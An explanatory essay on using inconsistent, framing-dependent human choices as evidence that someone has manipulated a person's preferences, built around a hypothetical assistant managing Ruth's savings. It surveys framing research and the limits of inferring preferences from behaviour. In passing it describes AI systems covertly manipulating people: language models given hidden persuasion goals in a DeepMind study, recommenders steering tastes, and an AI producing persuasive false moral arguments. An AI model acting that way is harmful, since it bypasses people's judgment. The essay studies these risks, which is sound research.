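# Framing-dependent and inconsistent choices as evidence of manipulation

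## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the same options are presented differently. Psychologists have studied these effects for about half a century, mostly as a weakness in human decision-making. They may also be useful in AI safety. If an AI learns what a person wants from the person's choices, contradictory choices might be a sign that somebody has tampered with those wants. The reliability of this sign depends largely on how often people contradict themselves without any tampering.

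In a hypothetical case, Ruth is 71 and keeps her savings in a deposit account. Her bank offers to move them into an investment fund, and an AI assistant that manages her money has to work out whether she wants this. She faces the choice several times before anything becomes final, and each time the fund has the same fees and the same history of losing money in one year out of ten. She agrees to move her savings when the bank's letter mentions that the fund held its value or grew in nine years out of ten, but declines when it mentions the one losing year. On the bank's website, she tends to choose whichever option is on the large green button. She agrees when her nephew, who earns a commission on the sale, sits beside her, but declines on an otherwise identical evening alone.

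Each of these changes is a flip, meaning that a person chooses differently between the same options when only the circumstances of choosing change. The wording and the green button belong to the frame, which is the way someone describes or lays out a choice, including its wording, order and default. The button works through salience, which is how much a feature of the choice draws attention. Wording partly works that way too, since a losing year that nobody mentions is easy to overlook. The nephew is a different kind of circumstance because he changes who is in the room but not the letter.

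The observer is whoever infers a person's preferences from their choices. Here, the observer is the assistant. It could fail Ruth by misreading her and moving money she would rather have left alone. A worse failure would be to learn mostly from the evenings when the nephew was there, and then work for years towards a wish he planted.

### How an AI reads wants from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which is a numerical description of what someone wants, and the machine learns to act in ways that score highly on it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine instead observes behaviour and infers which reward function would explain it. Ruth's reward function might give a large number to keeping her money safe, a smaller one to seeing it grow, and some number to pleasing her nephew.

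A reward function does not produce behaviour by itself. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add a planner, which is whatever turns a person's wants into actions, including all the person's biases and mistakes. The planner p takes in a reward function R and outputs a policy π, the full rule for what the person would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. For example, Ruth's policy has her say yes when alone with the nine-good-years letter, no when alone with the losing-year letter, and yes when the nephew is there. Her policy also covers the situations in which someone manipulates her.

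Even a perfect observer sees only the policy, so it has to assume something about the planner before it can infer the wants. The usual assumption is that people act optimally, or optimally apart from random slips. Suppose the nephew is there on nine occasions out of ten, and Ruth agrees on those nine and declines on the tenth. An assistant that allows only for random slips will conclude that she wants the fund quite badly and slipped once. In Armstrong and Mindermann's commercial example of the same error, a system shows people manipulative adverts, the people buy the products, and the system concludes that they really like them. The purchases provide no evidence that would correct this conclusion. An observer with a richer model of the planner could hold the wants fixed and attribute the purchases to the adverts, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved in the same paper that choices alone do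 not force it to.

The purchases may also change the buyers' preferences. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, stress that preference and behaviour cause each other. A recommender system, the software that picks the next song or video, learns people's tastes from their clicks and steers them towards certain items. This can set off a loop in which the steered behaviour gradually changes their tastes. Such a system both observes people's tastes and is suspected of manipulating them, and it can end up in both roles without anyone planning it.

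### Wei Dai's worry, and a test that came out of it

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, stated the general form of this worry in two short posts on the forum LessWrong, dated 13 and 16 December 2018 and tagged *Human-AI Safety*. Dai started from the observation that machine-learning systems do well on inputs like their training data but can fail absurdly on unfamiliar inputs or ones designed to fool them. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different in this respect.

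If they are not, an AI with good intentions could do damage. It could give people power faster than their moral development can keep up, or offer pleasures that some part of them cannot resist. If someone sincerely asked it for moral advice, it could produce arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Even an honest attempt to find out what people most want could turn into a search for the inputs that fool them. Dai also worried about deliberate corruption, where attack looks easier than defence. An AI trying to change someone's values can check whether the person now holds the new ones, but an AI trying to protect the person first has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and Dai saw no clear way to do that.

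Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who wrote a newsletter on alignment, thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looks, because people can reason explicitly and notice when something is wrong. Dai agreed that gut feeling and explicit reasoning check each other, but added that both can go wrong in the same direction, and that the check would probably fail against an optimiser much stronger than another human. Another commenter asked how a person's values could be corrupt if those values are themselves the standard. Dai had no formal answer, only the intuition that values make sense within a limited range of situations and become more or less random outside it, and that nobody should treat the random part as what the person really wants.

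One of Dai's ideas was that an AI should ultimately answer to idealised people, such as a simulated person in a familiar, safe setting beyond the reach of powerful manipulators, and should treat real people as a guide to what the idealised ones would want. Shah restated this idea in a comment under the first post and added that if real people ended up in unfamiliar situations and began to contradict one another a lot, the AI could treat their values as corrupted, ignore them, and try to infer what the idealised people would say.

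Dai objected in the same thread that real people might all go wrong in the same direction, leaving no contradiction to notice. Dai argued that the AI should therefore work out the idealised answer as soon as it can, and meanwhile protect itself against corruption it cannot yet detect. Shah accepted this, and the newsletter's summary changed the trigger from contradiction to real people coming to want something different from what the idealised people want.

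The first version still deserves attention because an observer can apply it. The assistant can count Ruth's contradictions tonight, but it has no idealised Ruth to consult. Shah was writing about people who contradict one another, and the obvious innocent explanation is that different people want different things. Ruth contradicts herself, which looks more suspicious but may not be.

### Manipulation and its neighbours

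Manipulation is influence that changes a person's choice or preference by bypassing their judgment of reasons. The nephew could get Ruth into the fund in several ways, only some of which are manipulative.

He could inform Ruth by handing her the table of fees and the fund's ten-year history, and leaving. If she changes her mind after reading them, she has not flipped in the relevant sense, because she now knows something she didn't know before. He could persuade her by arguing that inflation is reducing the value of her deposit, mentioning his commission, and letting her check the figures with someone else. He could coerce her by saying he will stop driving her to hospital appointments unless she signs. Coercion works by making the alternative unbearable, and Ruth knows exactly what is happening to her. Or he could manipulate her by waiting for the evening after a friend's funeral, remarking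 that a responsible aunt would have settled her affairs by now, keeping quiet about the commission, and sliding the form across the table.

These cases follow the usual definitions fairly closely. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), coercion restricts a person's acceptable alternatives, persuasion openly appeals to deliberation, and manipulation covertly subverts the person's decision-making. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives a similar family example, in which Irving wants Tonya to change her plans. He has run out of reasons and will not use force, so he turns to charm, exaggeration, guilt, or a mood that makes his option look better than it is. Noggle's *Manipulation in politics* (2021) says it is important but difficult to tell manipulation apart from persuasion, coercion and physical force. The *International AI Safety Report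 2026* (2026) likewise treats the line between manipulation and rational persuasion as contested.

The green button shows why. It is a nudge, a change in the layout of a choice that leaves every option open. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* compares an AI agent that prompts someone to stand up because their vital signs look worrying with one that gives the identical prompt mainly to satisfy an insurer. The first may be help and the second exploitative manipulation, so on this view much depends on whose interest the prompt serves. The definition by judgment gives a different answer, since a button can bypass Ruth's reasoning whether or not it leads her to a good choice, and her click looks the same in both cases.

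Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in the laboratory in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Their nine studies at Google DeepMind included 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who made decisions about public policy, finance or health. Some discussed the decision with a language model that had a covert goal. In one condition the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative cues, and in another they gave it no cues and told it not to deceive. A control group read information cards that leaned one way. Everyone rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after, then did tasks with real consequences, one of which involved money.

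The model shifted beliefs and behaviour. But the researchers named their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy, because honest argument, manipulative cues or both could have changed a person's mind. The frequency of the cues also did not consistently predict how well the influence worked. So even the researchers, who had written the model's instructions and could measure the cues it used, could not tell from a changed choice what kind of influence had caused it, and Ruth's assistant has far less information than they had.

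Ruth's own view of the process might help, if the assistant could learn it. Franklin and colleagues use the term "preference-change preferences" for what people want about how their wants come about. Ruth might be glad to change her mind because of a good argument and furious to learn that she had changed it out of guilt. Asking her in advance has a weakness, which Armstrong (2017) illustrates in *New circumstances, new values?* with a pleasant ten-minute conversation. Nearly everyone would approve of such a conversation but object to brainwashing. An AI may be able to brainwash someone through a pleasant conversation, and it is hard to say how much people's earlier approval rested on the belief that this cannot happen.

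### Two explanations of Ruth

The first hypothesis about Ruth is that she has a manipulated preference, meaning that the nephew got around her judgment and changed what she chooses. The second is ordinary human bias. Under this hypothesis, nobody has manipulated her, and her answers are influenced by whatever is in front of her, as most people's are.

The second possibility doesn't require a manipulator, and people also choose inconsistently in settings where nobody has an obvious stake. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied people who rate chatbot replies to produce training data (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses such ratings). One person was shown the same neutral reply to a question about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model on two occasions, and scored it 87 on one and 54 on the other. The reply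 could be read as balanced or as evasive, and a different reading probably stood out each time. Ghafouri and colleagues treat stability over time and across equivalent wordings as signs of a genuine preference. Without that stability, the person may have no settled preference and may have put together an answer on the spot. Ruth, similarly, may never have had a view about the fund that anyone could have corrupted.

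Ruth's choices should flip under both hypotheses, but in different patterns. If the nephew is behind it, the flips should favour him by moving her towards the fund, and they should begin after he took an interest in her savings. His presence should make little difference to choices that earn him nothing. If the cause is ordinary bias, the wording should push her either towards or away from the fund, regardless of who wrote it. Strangers should flip on the same two letters, and Ruth should be just as changeable about her phone contract.

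By that standard, her record is mixed. The letters sway her in both directions when she is alone, and she follows the green button wherever the bank puts it, which looks like bias. Her choices on evenings with her nephew fit manipulation better, though they would also make sense if she enjoys pleasing him or understands the form once he has explained it.

The hypotheses also overlap. Akbulut and colleagues count exploiting people's biases as a way of manipulating them, so a nephew who knows his aunt may make sure that the nine-good-years letter is the one she reads. Both her bias and his choice of letter would then explain her answer. To catch him, the assistant would have to find out who chose the letter, which it cannot learn from Ruth's answers. If he had instead persuaded her completely, she would say yes to both letters, alone or in company, and her record would look like that of a woman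 with firm views of her own.

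## How often ordinary choices flip, and what a flip is worth as evidence

Ruth's contradictions count as evidence against her nephew only if she would contradict herself less often without him. Psychologists and economists have measured for decades how often people contradict themselves when nobody profits from a particular answer, and the rates are high. These rates may overstate the effect of an ordinary letter from a bank, because the subjects were mostly students choosing between gambles or imaginary programmes, and the experimenters usually picked wordings that they expected to change people's choices.

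### What wording does to a group

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The sure programme was chosen by 72%. Another 155 students chose between the same programmes described by the number of people who would die. Either 400 people would die, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the sure programme.

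Tversky and Kahneman explained the gap with prospect theory, their account of how people judge risky choices. People see an outcome as a gain or a loss from some starting point, and each further life gained or lost matters a little less than the one before. The word "saved" sets the starting point at 600 deaths, and "die" sets it at none.

Some arithmetic shows how this reverses a choice. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted a curve to people's choices about money, in which a gain of x is worth x to the power of 0.88. If lives follow the same curve, saving 200 people for certain is worth about 106 and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth about 93, so the sure programme looks better. Counted in deaths, a certain loss of 400 weighs about 195 and a two-in-three chance of losing 600 weighs about 186, so the gamble looks less bad. (The full theory also bends the probabilities and makes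 losses weigh roughly twice as much as gains, but neither changes the ranking here.)

The effect has held up well, but the gap in later experiments is usually about half the original. In the 1981 experiment, choices under the two wordings differed by 50 percentage points. DeKay and colleagues (2022) varied the number of lives, the probabilities, the order of the options, and whether people, animals, crops or money were at stake, and found an average gap of about 26 points. A 1999 meta-analysis of more than 40 studies close to the original design found a gap of 22 points. Steiger and Kühberger (2018) corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, and still found an effect of about half a standard deviation. Im and Chen (2022) found a slightly larger effect among more than 100,000 people in 49 countries.

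Framing effects also appear outside epidemic problems. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, gave 365 Princeton students some of seven problems from earlier research, each in one of two versions. All seven showed a framing effect. Of the students who read survival rates for two cancer treatments, 27% chose radiation over surgery, compared with 51% of those who read death rates. LeBoeuf and Shafir also had half of the students write down a reason for each choice, to test the common idea that wording sways people because they don't think. Writing reasons did not reduce the framing effect, and in the cancer problem the students who wrote them were swayed more.

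Some changes of wording have much smaller effects. O'Keefe and Jensen pooled studies of persuasive messages that stress either the benefits of acting or the disadvantages of not acting, and found effects of around a tenth of a standard deviation. So an observer can't apply the flip rate for one kind of frame to another. Ruth's two letters are closest to the cancer problem, since they describe the same record, one by its good side and the other by its bad side. The 24-point swing in that problem suggests that plenty of people would flip on the letters.

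Salience, which the bank's green button relies on, also affects real purchases. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009) ran an experiment in a Californian supermarket whose shelf tags, like most in America, left out the sales tax added at the till. For three weeks they added tags showing the price with tax for some goods, and sales of those goods fell by about 8% compared with goods that kept the old tags. The tax had not changed, and most shoppers they surveyed knew which goods were taxed, so the tags mainly reminded people of a cost they would otherwise have overlooked.

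Businesses seem to have long understood this. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, repeat Tversky and Kahneman's remark that the credit-card lobby reportedly insisted that shops charging card users more call the difference a cash discount, not a card surcharge.

### From groups to individual people

None of these numbers is the chance that a particular person flips. An 8% fall in sales could mean that one buyer in twelve stayed away, or that many people bought slightly less. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, 28% of the people who read about lives saved took the gamble, compared with 78% of those who read about deaths. If the groups were alike, at least 50% of people would choose differently under the two wordings. The true share could be much higher, because people who flip in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. It could be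 as high as 94%, if 22% would gamble only when they read about lives saved, 72% only when they read about deaths, and 6% both times.

To measure how many people actually flip, an experimenter has to show the same person both versions. LeBoeuf and Shafir did this with 292 students, putting about 50 minutes of other tasks between the two versions of the disease problem. Of these students, 72% were consistent choosers, meaning people who pick the same option under every frame compared, and 28% flipped. On a problem about two election candidates, in which the versions differed in who stood for the status quo, 38% flipped. A quarter of those who flipped on the disease problem, and 43% on the election problem, went in the opposite direction from what prospect theory predicts. So when one person flips, what looks like a framing effect is sometimes just a change of mind.

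The 28% is probably also too low. In the version each student saw first, 25% of those who read about lives saved took the gamble, against 57% of those who read about deaths. This 32-point gap means at least 32% of students would answer differently under the two wordings if they saw each one fresh. Fewer than that flipped, presumably because some recognised the problem the second time and stuck to their earlier answer. Students who enjoy effortful thinking did this more often, and 79% of them were consistent on the disease problem against 65% of the rest, although the wording had swayed their first answers just as much.

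This is a problem for Ruth's assistant. If the letter about the nine good years arrives first, a careful Ruth may say yes, then say yes again after reading about the losing year because she remembers her first answer. She would be consistent because she thinks carefully, but her answer would still depend on which letter the bank happened to send first.

Wyszynski and Diederich (2023), in *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm*, collected many more choices from each person. In their online experiment, 262 people each made 64 choices, with five seconds for each. The choices formed 32 pairs with identical numbers and opposite wording, and on average people flipped on 35% of the pairs. Carelessness is not the obvious explanation, because these people had passed repeated attention checks at which many others dropped out. The group as a whole shifted much less,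 taking the gamble 34.5% of the time when the wording was about survival and 45.8% when it was about death. Together, these results imply that about 23 of every 100 pairs flipped the way the wording pushed and about 12 flipped the other way.

Some people never flipped, and at least one flipped on all 32 pairs. In an earlier laboratory experiment, 43 students had only one or three seconds to answer. Their average flip rate was 67% (72% with one second and 62% with three), higher than the 50% that tossing a coin would produce. If Ruth's bank had given her a countdown clock, many more flips would be unremarkable.

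An observer can't easily tell in advance who flips a lot. Wyszynski and Diederich gave everyone questionnaires on how analytically or intuitively they think and how they approach risk, and none of the scores correlated with the number of flips in either experiment. LeBoeuf and Shafir did find a link with thoughtfulness, but they also report that Levin and colleagues found none when a week separated the two versions, by which time fewer people would remember their first answer. So the assistant would learn little about how often Ruth flips from knowing that she is reflective, and would have to watch her choices instead.

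### Asking differently, and asking again

People also contradict themselves when an experimenter changes the form of the question. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered students pairs of bets, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 (with a 1% chance of losing $1) and a 33% chance of winning $16 (with a 67% chance of losing $2). The two bets pay almost the same on average. The students first chose between the bets in each pair and later priced each bet separately. Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair in which they had chosen the safer one.

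Economists were suspicious of these preference reversals at first. According to Cailloux and Destercke, some sceptics tried to trace them to flaws in the experiments but eventually accepted that the reversals were real, and researchers now argue only about the explanation. Cailloux and Destercke also describe a case that involves no gambling. One programme would clean up a polluted beach completely for $750,000 a year, and another would clean it partly for $250,000. Of 104 people asked to choose, 48% wanted the full clean-up. Another 170 were asked to fill in a missing figure that would make the two programmes equally good, and their answers implied that only 12% preferred the full clean-up. People seem to give more weight to the pollution when they choose and more to the money when they name a sum. Ruth might likewise pick the fund over the deposit and then, if the bank asked what interest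 rate would make the deposit just as attractive, name a rate it already pays.

People sometimes change their answers even when the question is identical. Hey and Orme (1994) gave 80 people 100 choices between gambles, then presented the same choices again in a later session, and roughly a quarter of the answers changed. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, studied why. They gave 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles ten choices between two lotteries, and repeated each choice several times, mixed in with the others, without telling the students. In three of the questions, one lottery was at least as good as the other whatever the dice roll. In three more, one lottery was clearly better, and in four "hard" questions, each lottery had its own advantages.

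Of the 80 students, 90% changed their answer to at least one question when asked the same questions three times. Almost all the changes were on the hard questions, where 39% to 51% of students varied on any given question, compared with at most 6% on the others. When three answers to a two-way choice are not all the same, two of the three possible pairs differ. Any two answers to a hard question therefore had about a 26% to 34% chance of disagreeing, which is close to Hey and Orme's figure of a quarter.

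Agranov and Ortoleva then told the students that each question would come three times in a row, which rules out forgetting and leaves little time for a change of mood. Still, 71% varied their answers. The students were paid for one randomly chosen round, so spreading answers to build a balanced portfolio made no financial sense. In some rounds they could also pay one token, worth five cents, to have a simulated coin choose between the lotteries, and 29% did so at least once. Asked afterwards, 79% of those who had varied their answers said they had done it on purpose, mostly to hedge. In a follow-up with a single repeated question and stakes ten times higher, half of the people still gave mixed answers.

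Asking a question three times in a row may itself encourage people to vary their answers. Their willingness to pay for a coin flip only partly answers this objection, since they could have varied their answers for free. Better evidence comes from outside the laboratory. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) describes a German clearing house for university places that made applicants submit several rankings of universities at the same time, of which only one, picked at random, would count. 14% of applicants submitted rankings that contradicted one another, even though they could gain nothing by it and the choice affected their own education.

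The same overview covers an experiment in which people made each decision 20 times. Those who mixed their answers in one kind of task tended to mix them in the others, while some people always gave the same answer. This helps an observer, because it means changeability is partly a lasting trait. If Ruth goes back and forth over her phone contract, she'll probably do the same over her savings.

### Why unmanipulated people flip

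As with the people who rated chatbot replies, one explanation is that there is no settled preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues trace the idea to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions bore little relation to the answers they had given months or years earlier. John Zaller later proposed a mechanism in which people hold considerations, some for and some against, and answer a question by sampling whichever are salient at that moment. Ruth's considerations might include her dislike of losing money, a newspaper article about inflation and her fondness for her nephew. A different sample would give a different answer, and no sample is more truly hers than the others.

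Cailloux and Destercke define preferring a to b as an intuitive attraction to a that persists over a reasonable length of time and through any irrelevant change of context. By that definition, Ruth doesn't prefer either the fund or the deposit to the other, so her preferences are incomplete. An assistant that can only record "fund" or "deposit" will record a preference she doesn't have.

Attention can also make choices flip, even when people already have preferences. In the disease problem, the description of the sure programme, "200 people will be saved", doesn't mention the other 400. When the political scientist James Druckman stated both that 200 people would be saved and that 400 would die, the framing effect disappeared. On this account, wording matters largely because people think about what it mentions. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, found something similar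 for repeated questions. They reproduced Agranov and Ortoleva's main result and found that people's choices vary most when salient features of the two lotteries conflict, such as the probabilities of the best and worst outcomes. Task difficulty and mental load did not explain the pattern. Choosing between a fund that usually grows but sometimes loses money and a deposit that does neither involves this kind of conflict.

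Then there is noise. On this view Ruth knows what she wants and sometimes misses. Agranov and Ortoleva describe a standard model in which a person deciding between options a and b builds up evidence X from one moment to the next:

X(t) = X(t−1) + α(u(a) − u(b)) + ε(t)

Here u(a) and u(b) are the values of the options to the person, α sets how strongly the difference between them affects X, and ε is random noise. The person picks a once X rises above an upper limit and b once it falls below a lower one. If a is much better, the person nearly always picks it, but if the two are close in value, the noise often decides the choice. Flips should therefore be common when the values are nearly equal and rare otherwise.

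The students' choices did not fit this very well. The gap in expected value between two lotteries explained little about who flipped and on which questions, and the hard questions were not always the ones with the smallest gap. This matters for the assistant in the previous section that assumed people act optimally apart from random slips. It treats a flip as a sign that the options are close in value, but a flip may only mean that they are good in different ways. Noise still plausibly explains some of the flips, including some in the opposite direction from the one the wording favors. In their 2022 overview, Agranov and Ortoleva treat deliberate mixing as a cause alongside changing preferences and mistakes.

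### Flips that make sense

Some flips are not mistakes. A person who describes a treatment by its survivors rather than its deaths usually has a reason, and a listener may sensibly draw a conclusion from that choice. A bank has little incentive to mention its own fund's losing year, so if one does, Ruth may conclude that the bank is worried about that year. The two letters then give her different information, so her different answers do not contradict each other.

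The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further and defends people who know that both descriptions fit the same act. In his example, from Greek tragedy, Agamemnon has to decide whether to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. The killing would be both obedience to Artemis and the murder of his child. Each description brings out reasons that the other leaves in the background, so Bermúdez thinks Agamemnon can rationally value the act differently under each. Ruth's case is similar. Signing the form puts her savings at risk and also does her nephew a favor. If she is drawn to signing when she thinks about him and put off when she thinks about money, she is responding to real reasons both times.

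One reply is that this covers only descriptions that bring out different considerations. A 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of failure bring out the same one, and it is hard to see a reason to want a project under one description and not the other. Framing can also leave people plainly worse off. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 students to make two decisions together. Most preferred a sure $240 to a 25% chance of $1,000, and most preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $750.

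73% picked that combination, which adds up to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite combination, which only 3% picked, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better whatever happens. When 86 other students saw the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one. The first group had looked at the decisions one at a time, and it would be odd to say that they had responded to a different set of reasons.

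Bermúdez could accept all of this and still be right about Agamemnon. The assistant doesn't need to decide whether a flip is reasonable or foolish in order to judge the nephew, because both kinds raise the base rate equally when no manipulator is behind them. It does need to decide this before choosing what to do next, since Ruth might want help with a slip of attention but resent help with a real dilemma.

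### The arithmetic of one flip

An observer can weigh a flip as evidence by using these rates to compute a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the flip is if someone has manipulated Ruth than if nobody has. Suppose, for illustration, that before seeing any flips the assistant gives manipulation a 5% chance, and that 40% of manipulated people and 25% of unmanipulated people would flip on a pair of letters like hers. The 25% is in line with the experiments on unmanipulated people, but the 5% and the 40% are guesses.

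The likelihood ratio of one flip is 0.40 / 0.25 = 1.6. At the starting estimate of 5%, 500 of every 10,000 people in Ruth's position are being manipulated, and 200 of those flip. Of the other 9,500, 2,375 flip. Manipulation victims therefore make up 200 of the 2,575 people who flip, or about 8%, so Ruth's flip raises the assistant's estimate that she is being manipulated from 5% to about 8%. If she had given the same answer to both letters, the estimate would have dropped to about 4%. An assistant that raised the alarm at every flip would be wrong more than nine times out of ten.

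A flip on an easy question would be much stronger evidence. Agranov and Ortoleva's students almost never changed their choice when one lottery was clearly better. If unmanipulated people flip on such a question only 2% of the time and manipulated people still flip 40% of the time, the ratio is 20 and the probability of manipulation rises from 5% to about 51%. But 40% is a high estimate, because a manipulator would also find it harder to talk someone out of an obviously better option. At 10%, the ratio is 5 and the probability is about 21%. So if Ruth has always refused to pay a fee for nothing and suddenly agrees to one, that gives the assistant more reason for concern than all her wavering over the fund.

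### Four flips in ten, and the cost of not knowing Ruth

More observations should help. Suppose, as before, that a manipulated person flips 40% of the time, and that the assistant sees four flips in ten pairs of choices. If the pairs are independent and a person flips at rate r, the chance of exactly four flips is 210 × r⁴ × (1 − r)⁶, where 210 is the number of ways to place four flips among ten pairs. The strength of the evidence depends on how often Ruth would flip if nobody had manipulated her.

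| Ruth's flip rate without manipulation | Chance of exactly four flips in ten | Likelihood ratio for manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 210 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9⁶ = 0.0112 | 0.2508 / 0.0112 ≈ 22 |
| 25% | 210 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75⁶ = 0.1460 | 0.2508 / 0.1460 ≈ 1.7 |
| 40% | 210 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6⁶ = 0.2508 | 1 |
| Equally likely to be 10%, 25% or 40% | (0.0112 + 0.1460 + 0.2508) / 3 = 0.1360 | 0.2508 / 0.1360 ≈ 1.8 |

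If the assistant knows that Ruth normally flips 10% of the time, four flips in ten raise the probability of manipulation from 5% to about 54%. If it doesn't know which of the three rates is hers, the same four flips raise it to about 9%. The nephew's actions and Ruth's answers are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the assistant knows about her planner, including its biases and mistakes.

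The flips are weaker evidence of manipulation because they could also mean that Ruth changes her mind easily. An assistant that assumes nobody has manipulated her, and that starts with the three flip rates equally likely, would give a 61% chance to the 40% rate after seeing the four flips, 36% to the 25% rate and only 3% to the 10% rate. It would then put the flips down to Ruth's character, when they should have counted as evidence against her nephew.

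Recording more choices of the same kind can raise the probability of manipulation to about 14% at most. Seeing 40 flips in 100 pairs practically rules out the 10% and 25% rates, but that record is just as likely if Ruth flips 40% of the time on her own as if she is manipulated. Since the assistant initially gave that 40% rate a one in three chance, the likelihood ratio can't rise above about 3.

It helps to have a record of Ruth's choices from a time when nobody was trying to manipulate her. Suppose the assistant has ten earlier pairs of choices in which she flipped once. The 10% flip rate is then the most likely of the three, at about 63%, with 31% for the 25% rate and 7% for the 40% rate. Four flips in the next ten pairs would now have a likelihood ratio of about 3.7, twice the ratio without the record, and would raise the probability of manipulation to about 16%. A longer record with the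 same share of flips would bring the ratio closer to 22.

Real figures would be less clear-cut, because people remember their earlier answers and sometimes vary them on purpose. Ten pairs of choices therefore provide less evidence than ten independent trials. The calculation also leaves out whether the flips favoured the nephew. The earlier record is useful only if it predates his influence. If he had already been dropping hints when the assistant began to watch, the assistant would mistake Ruth's manipulated choices for her ordinary ones.

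## Why choices alone cannot show which preference is genuine

The calculation about Ruth's reversals used guesses about how often she changes her mind, with and without someone trying to sway her. A longer record would improve those guesses. But Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even if the assistant knew what Ruth would choose on every possible evening, after every possible letter and in any company, it could not work out what she wants from her choices alone. It could predict with certainty that she will sign when her nephew sits beside her, but not whether he had planted the wish or helped her act on one she already had.

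### Any want fits any behaviour

The proof uses a simple model of a person. At each moment she is in some situation, takes one of a limited number of actions, and moves to a new situation, perhaps partly by chance. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A policy π picks one action for each situation. A situation can include everything that has happened so far, so Ruth's actions can depend on her past. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and the pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π. If π is Ruth's policy, a compatible pair fully explains what she does.

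The first half of the theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. None of Ruth's choices would contradict the claim that she loves losing money above everything else, because her planner might make her behave as she does regardless of what she loves. The second half is that any planner able to produce π will produce it from some reward function. So Ruth's behaviour rules out no reward function, and it rules out only those planners that could never have produced it.

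Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but the result matters because more data cannot resolve the ambiguity it identifies. Economists and machine-learning researchers have long known that several reward functions can fit the same choices, even when they assume that people choose rationally, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Some of these ambiguities are harmless. Adding the same amount to every reward, for instance, changes no choice. Others disappear when the observer watches the person in more environments or makes one modest assumption. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serial fiction, in which the researchers set the value of giving up on a story at zero and could then separate enjoyment of the next episode from anticipation of later ones. Observing Ruth in more environments would not help, because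 a planner that ignores her wants can reproduce whatever she does in all of them.

An assistant in this position also cannot protect Ruth by being careful. Regret is the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward the chosen policy earned, both judged by the person's true reward function. Everitt and colleagues showed in 2017 that if an agent knows nothing about the true reward function, then whatever policy it follows, some reward function gives it at least half the largest possible regret. Suppose the assistant must decide once whether to move Ruth's savings or leave them. Its worst outcome is choosing an option worth −1 to her when the other was worth 1, a regret of 2. Tossing a coin would earn 0 on average in that case, a regret of 1, and no other way of deciding guarantees a smaller regret. A conference reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's draft thought its regret argument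 added little to Everitt and colleagues' theorem and that the original contribution was the argument about simplicity that follows.

The theorem also shows where the earlier likelihood ratios came from. To weigh two accounts of Ruth's wants against each other, an observer needs the probability of her behaviour under each of them:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summed over all planners p

Here P(p) is the probability that Ruth has planner p, and the sum cannot be calculated without it. The earlier calculation used a guess about planners, namely that an unmanipulated person flips on 25% of pairs and a manipulated one on 40%. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

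### Three useless explanations

Whatever Ruth's policy is, Armstrong and Mindermann can write down three compatible pairs that would be useless to anyone trying to help her. They call these pairs degenerate.

One combines a reward function that is zero everywhere with an "indifferent" planner, which returns π whatever the reward function is. On this account, Ruth wants nothing and goes through her evenings mechanically, so nothing that happens to her savings is better or worse for her.

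Another has a "greedy" planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward function that gives 1 to whatever π would do and 0 to everything else. This Ruth says no to the losing-year letter and yes to the other because each answer is what she wants at that moment. Nobody could manipulate her into acting against her wishes, because she would want whatever she ended up doing.

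The last pair negates both the planner and the reward of the greedy pair. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so the negative of the greedy planner takes the action with the lowest reward. The two negations cancel, so this pair predicts the same choices as the greedy pair, even though it implies that Ruth always does what she wants least.

### Why simplicity does not pick the right explanation

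Physicists also have rival theories that no experiment can tell apart. Armstrong's *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes an invented one in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly where general relativity says it will go. Physicists reject the angels by Occam's razor, because the theory without them is simpler. Even if they were wrong, it would make no practical difference, since both theories make the same predictions. Rival accounts of what Ruth wants also agree about what she will do, but the choice between them matters because an AI that acted on them would do very different things with her money.

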